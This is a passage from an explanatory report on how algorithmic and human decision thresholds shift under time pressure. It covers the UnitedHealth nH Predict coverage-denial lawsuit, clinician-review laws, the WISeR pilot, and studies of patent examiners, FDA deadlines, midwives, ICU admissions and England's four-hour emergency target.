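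The best-known dispute over automated denials concerns nH Predict, a program that predicts how much care a patient will need in a nursing facility and afterwards. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages such care for several insurers. UnitedHealth's parent company bought naviHealth in 2020. In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage.

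UnitedHealth denies this. Its subsidiary Optum says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and is not used to make coverage decisions, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, the projection would in effect have determined the length of stay, no matter who signed the decision. Staff would have had more room for exceptions if the goal applied to an average over many patients.

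The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, which bases the figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Few patients appeal, so this isn't an error rate for all the program's predictions. The claim was still circulating as breaking news in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

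Official investigations have found problems at UnitedHealth and naviHealth but haven't established that the program caused them. According to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after the purchase of naviHealth. The insurers told the subcommittee that people made all final denials, but the subcommittee documented ways employees may have been pressured to follow the software. The inspector general found that naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests for nursing facility admission, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11 percent. The insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

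Two details weaken the link to nH Predict. The inspector general counted requests for admission, whereas much of the lawsuit concerns notices that ended coverage for patients already in a facility. And naviHealth denied more requests than others did for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where, according to a sworn statement in the case, it doesn't use the program. Its strictness must therefore have other causes too, such as its instructions to staff.

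The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny coverage. A judge dismissed several claims but let two contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its care coordinators. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code.

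In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue, among other things, that members paid too much for insurance that didn't include the promised review. If that argument succeeds, UnitedHealth could owe money to members who never appealed, which would raise its private share considerably. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

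The plaintiffs do not yet have permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) sets 31 December 2026 as the deadline for their request and December 2027 as the date the case should be ready for trial. Both dates may be postponed, since the court asked in September for proposals to extend the remaining deadlines.

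### Requiring a clinician to decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Signing denials in batches without seeing any records, as Cigna's former doctors described, would break this rule.

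Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna was using PxDx, and Cigna's lawyers approved the system. A doctor's signature doesn't show that anyone read the file. A regulator could learn more by checking the time spent on each case, which Cigna evidently recorded, or by planting some valid claims among the suspect ones and counting how many the doctors approve.

Michigan has required trained staff to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Past cases suggest this should reduce false accusations, though investigators were still wrong in 44 percent of the earlier cases they handled. During the pandemic, the agency made the opposite mistake and paid billions of dollars to fraudsters, Bridge Michigan reports.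 A surge in new claims probably contributed more to those payments than the review rule did.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage cover both the standard of evidence and who applies it. Since 2024 insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, and the federal Medicare agency (CMS) has said that an algorithm can't deny care without considering the individual patient's circumstances. So far there is little sign that denials have fallen. Insurers denied 6.4 percent of requests in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024. UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities was 12.6 percent in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024. These rates are an imperfect test, because UnitedHealth began exempting some providers with good records from prior authorization. That removes requests it would have approved and raises the denial rate for the rest.

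The evidence for automatic outside review is somewhat better. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and the federal marketplace for individual insurance have no such automatic review. In 2025, insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid and 43 percent in the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look at appeals more carefully. However, the three programmes cover different patients and services, and outside review does not help people who never appeal.

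### Vendors paid from savings

On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot that brings more prior authorization to traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers selected services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for joint and back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and CMS pays them a share of the money their denials save.

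This payment works like the fee for a resolved conversation, except that the vendor earns it by denying coverage. A company that received a tenth of the savings would earn $1,000 for denying a $10,000 implant and nothing for approving it. If it lost the fee whenever a denial was reversed, and 2 percent of denials were reversed, as in traditional Medicare in 2022, it would give back an average of $20 per denial. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make each denial and adjusts payments for the quality of the vendor's work. Vendors' caution will depend on how much those adjustments can cost them.

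There is a good case for checking these services, which CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and abuse. An earlier programme that required authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and CMS concluded that it had maintained the quality of care and access to it. But that programme used Medicare's ordinary contractors, whose pay doesn't rise when they deny more requests.

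The appeal rate will be a poor measure of whether WISeR's denials are correct. CMS could find out by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong only when it reopened cases that nobody had appealed.

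## Examiners and clinicians under time pressure

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each denial, but their record doesn't show what they would have decided with more time. To find that out, researchers need to compare how the same people, or very similar ones, decide similar cases under more and less pressure. They have looked for such comparisons at a patent office, a drug regulator, a maternity unit, intensive care units and emergency departments. Pressure sometimes made people act on less evidence and sometimes made them more cautious, and in one case the hurry probably saved lives.

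### Patents granted in half the time

American patent law favours the applicant, because an examiner must grant a patent unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and corresponding with the applicant. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the time allowed by technical field and by the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts that time by roughly 10 to 15 percent, so a senior examiner gets about half as long as a junior one for the same application.

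In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure the effect of review time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't get easier ones.

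The table shows the hours allowed in a simple and a complex field, and how much an examiner's grant rate had risen since grade GS-7. The last column separates the effect of promotion from the effect of years of experience.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise, experience separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
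| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, some signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Growing experience doesn't explain the rise in grant rates. Examiners' grant rates eventually fell as they spent longer in a grade, until the next promotion raised them again. After eight years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade.

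Examiners apparently searched less after each promotion, though they may never have changed their minds about what deserves a patent. Refusals for obviousness take the longest, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. These made up a smaller share of refusals after each promotion, and examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted. Since the law treats an unsuccessful search as a reason to grant, searching less had the same effect as lowering the threshold for granting.

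The extra patents seem to have been poor ones. The European and Japanese patent offices apply standards similar to the American office's but spend more on each application. Among American patents whose owners also applied to both offices, those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

A 7-point fall in the average share of patents that also succeed abroad implies a much larger fall among the extra patents granted. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and half of those also succeed abroad. At GS-14 the same examiner grants 70, of which 43 percent succeed abroad. About 30 patents succeed abroad in both cases, so almost none of the ten extra ones would. If the grant rate instead rises from 55 to 74, in line with the higher estimate, about a quarter of the extra patents would succeed abroad.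 Failure abroad doesn't prove that a patent is invalid, and Frakes and Wasserman call it an imperfect benchmark. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

The main alternative explanation is lighter supervision. The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign some or all decisions without a superior's approval, and people may be less careful when nobody reviews their work. But grant rates also rose with earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. In the first set of estimates, the last two promotions added only about 2 points each, less than any of the others. Supervisors could have informally reviewed work less closely after every promotion, but Frakes and Wasserman point out that they would then have had to review it more closely again as each examiner settled in. Carelessness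 also does not clearly explain why examiners cut back most on the most time-consuming kind of refusal. Time pressure is the better explanation, though lighter supervision may account for part of the effect.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing drugs since 1992, when it agreed to decide faster in return for fees from drug companies. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

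*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that drug approvals clustered just before deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to be withdrawn later or to receive severe warnings or safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a missed deadline is obvious at once and can cost an agency money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Under the invoice rule, a deadline makes deferring worse for the decision-maker, which lowers the threshold for approval.

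The figures have been disputed since an earlier study by Carpenter appeared in March 2008. It reported severe safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, the new figures were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings", the severe warnings the study counted, but said the FDA had missed many as well.

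The correction cut the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so if five of the 13 didn't belong there, chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

The FDA's side also objected to the analysis itself. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli repeated the later study with corrected data and more control variables, and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". One reason for caution is that a drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review, so it may well reach the deadline because it is risky. Carpenter and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching similar drugs, but matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data.

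Even if the link is real, the deadline may not have changed which drugs the FDA approved. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs at the end of the review, when staff settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. With another month, the FDA might have approved the same drug with a clearer warning. In that case, the deadline would have rushed the checking without changing the threshold for approval. The drug study is weaker evidence than the patent study because nobody can follow the same decision-maker through longer and shorter deadlines.

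### Midwives who call a doctor

A midwife has less time for each patient when more women are in labour, and can reduce the workload by calling a doctor. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016) studied 16,355 births over five years at a large British teaching hospital. A midwife looks after each woman and normally delivers the baby, but calls a doctor if the birth may need forceps, a vacuum pump or an emergency caesarean. Midwives earn a fixed salary, so the pay incentives that Shumsky and Pinker analysed don't apply.

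The hospital sets the midwives' rota at least two months ahead, but women arrive unpredictably, so workload depends largely on chance. Freeman and colleagues measured workload as the number of other patients per midwife during the three hours before each birth. They compared very quiet periods (0.39 patients per midwife) with very busy ones (1.90), after allowing for differences in the women's medical condition.

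| | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Labour induced with drugs: doctor-led delivery | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| Labour began by itself: doctor-led delivery | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Labour began by itself: epidural | 32.0% | 22.8% |

In induced labour, which is usually more complicated, midwives called a doctor more often when they were busy. Their threshold for delivering the baby themselves had gone up. When labour had begun by itself, busy midwives instead gave fewer epidurals, since a midwife has to stay with the woman for at least half an hour after one. Epidurals also make a doctor-led delivery more likely, so giving fewer of them led to fewer referrals.

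Across all births the two changes cancelled out, so workload had no detectable effect on referrals. A manager watching only the total would have concluded, as earlier theories of referral had assumed, that midwives made the same decisions however busy they were.

In the invoice example, a shortage of clerks lowered the threshold because each deferral took up the clerks' time. In the maternity unit, the midwife making the decision was short of time. Each referral saved the midwife some time but took up the doctors' time, since an emergency caesarean takes about an hour and a half.

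The busy midwives may have given worse care, so that more women really needed a doctor. Freeman and colleagues found no change in the babies' health scores or in how long mothers stayed afterwards, which counts against this. Severe tears did become more common, but the researchers found no connection with the midwives' referral decisions. Doctors may also have become more willing to step in, but they were probably busy at the same times, which would make them less available. The 5-point rise in referrals comes from a single hospital and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

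It is hard to say which threshold was right. The additional referrals cost the hospital about £61 per induced birth, while withholding epidurals saved about £200 per birth that began on its own. Freeman and colleagues see signs of unnecessary referrals when the unit was busy and unnecessary epidurals when it was quiet, though women who wanted pain relief and didn't get it might disagree about the epidurals.

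### Intensive care when beds are scarce

In intensive care, the shortage is of beds in the unit that receives the patient. In *ICU Admission Control*, Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015) examined decisions about more than 70,000 patients who had entered 15 hospitals through the emergency department. About one in ten went to an intensive care unit (ICU). The same team reports in *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes* that a third of patients entered hospital when more than 90 percent of ICU beds were occupied.

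Doctors admit fewer patients to the ICU when it is crowded, as Kim and colleagues note from studies in the United States, France, Israel and several other countries. A patient then has to be sicker to get a bed. If sending someone to intensive care counts as escalation, crowding lowers the threshold for treating the patient on an ordinary ward. The threshold shifts in the same direction as in the invoice example, and in the opposite direction from the shift for women with induced labour.

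Kim and colleagues used ICU crowding to estimate how much being refused a bed harms patients. Simply comparing patients inside and outside the ICU would be misleading, because doctors send the sickest ones there, partly for reasons that don't appear in the records. But whether a bed is free when a patient arrives is mostly luck, so they used it as a natural experiment. They estimate that ICU admission reduces bad outcomes, including a return to hospital after discharge and a later transfer to more intensive care, by 30 to 75 percent, depending on the outcome.

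The main doubt is whether a full ICU harms patients in ways other than denying them a bed. Hospital units share staff and equipment, so patients on the wards may recover more slowly when the ICU is busy. Kim and colleagues adjusted for how full each unit was while the patient was in it. If the adjustment was incomplete, some of the apparent benefit of an ICU bed comes from being in a less crowded hospital.

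Raising the threshold for admission may be reasonable, since a moderately ill patient in the last bed may keep out a much sicker one an hour later. But doctors could probably choose patients better. In a simulation of a hospital with 21 ICU beds, a rule designed to make the best use of the recorded data saved about $1.9 million a year compared with existing practice, about five times the benefit of adding another bed.

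The rule did worse than the doctors on some outcomes because it didn't use unrecorded information they could see, such as a patient's mental state. A simulated rule that also used this information produced more than three times the benefit.

### A deadline that saved lives

In 2004, England began requiring hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. It later lowered the target to 95 percent. Managers risked losing their jobs if their hospitals missed the target, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

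A target like this produces a spike in the number of patients who leave just before the limit. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to estimate how long those patients would have waited without the target and what would have happened to them. The target shortened the affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to give more treatment and admit more patients, and mortality fell by 14 percent.

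The deadline made doctors more cautious. Nobody else checks a decision to send a patient home, and doctors evidently wanted more confidence before making it. Admitting a patient also met the target, so a doctor who was still unsure after three hours and fifty minutes could move the patient to a ward, where the tests could continue. A patent examiner who runs out of time has no such option and must grant the patent. Whether a deadline raises or lowers a threshold therefore depends largely on what people can do with an undecided case when time runs out.

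Both the shorter waits and the additional admissions could have saved lives. When Gruber and colleagues compared patients by how ill they were and how crowded the hospital was, mortality fell most where waits had fallen most, but it did not fall more where admissions had risen more. In an article for VoxEU, the three economists acknowledge that this comparison isn't causal. An average reduction of 21 minutes is also surprisingly small to make so much difference, though waits may have fallen by much more for a few very ill patients.

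Later research supports the idea that waiting itself is dangerous. One extra patient died for every 82 whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. Those delays are much longer than the ones the target removed, so the figure can't confirm the 14 percent.

As England's experience illustrates, a study of time pressure should count the harm from waiting as well as the mistakes. The patent study leaves out little, because a few more hours with an examiner are unlikely to harm an invention much. The drug studies leave out more, because they count safety problems among drugs the FDA approved near its deadlines but not the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. Even if the deadlines caused some of those problems, they could have done more good than harm.

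### What carries over to software

A program's threshold stays the same however long the queue gets, until someone changes the setting or installs a new version, and either change can leave a record. The midwives' threshold moved without anyone deciding to move it, and it took five years of records to reveal the shift.

A fixed threshold is a disadvantage when the right threshold has changed. A program with a fixed rule would keep recommending patients for a full ICU, much as Waymo's cars kept requesting confirmation during the San Francisco blackout. A company can program the threshold to change with the queue, which gives the program some of a doctor's flexibility and a record of every change. But the company also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the maternity and intensive care studies show that this depends on whose time is short.

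Software can also end up with less time for each case, as examiners do when they are promoted. If a company saves money by having a model reason less, the model's answers may get worse. If they do, and its stated confidence doesn't fall too, it will act on more wrong answers at the same threshold.

The human studies apply most directly to the people who check the cases the software defers. An invoice clerk resembles a patent examiner, since both approve a case unless they find something wrong. In the earlier example, when volume doubled to 2,000 invoices a day and the threshold stayed at 0.90, the software paid 50 invoices wrongly and sent the clerks another 150 that it had misread. If the clerks try to check every invoice they are sent, they have half as long for each.

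Halving the time reduced refusals per 100 applications by a quarter in one version of the patent example (from 40 to 30) and by about two-fifths in the other (from 45 to 26). If the number of misread invoices the clerks catch fell by the same proportions, they would miss between 38 and 63.

| Response to 2,000 invoices a day | Errors per day |
|---|---|
| Hire more clerks, threshold 0.90 | 50 |
| Same clerks, half the time per check, a quarter of misreadings missed | about 88 |
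| Same clerks, half the time per check, two-fifths missed | about 113 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.85, same time per check | about 112 |
| Same clerks, 86 percent of misreadings missed, as with the Claude Code testers | about 180 |

Hurrying the clerks could therefore be better than lowering the threshold, but only if they still caught about six in ten of the misread invoices. Patent examiners are trained specialists, and many have a superior who reviews their work, so clerks could easily do worse.

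A company has to decide what happens to deferred cases that nobody reviews in time, as with Claude Code's unanswered prompts. If it approves them automatically, every shortage of reviewers lowers the threshold in practice.

Companies can find out how pressure affects their reviewers more easily than hospitals can. They can log how many cases were waiting at each decision, how long the reviewer took and whether the reviewer made a correction. If they assign cases at random, as the Patent Office generally does, they can compare corrections in busy and quiet hours without worrying that the difficult cases went to particular people. They should also compare each type of case separately, because the overall rate may stay the same while reviewers become stricter with one type and more lenient with another, as the midwives did.
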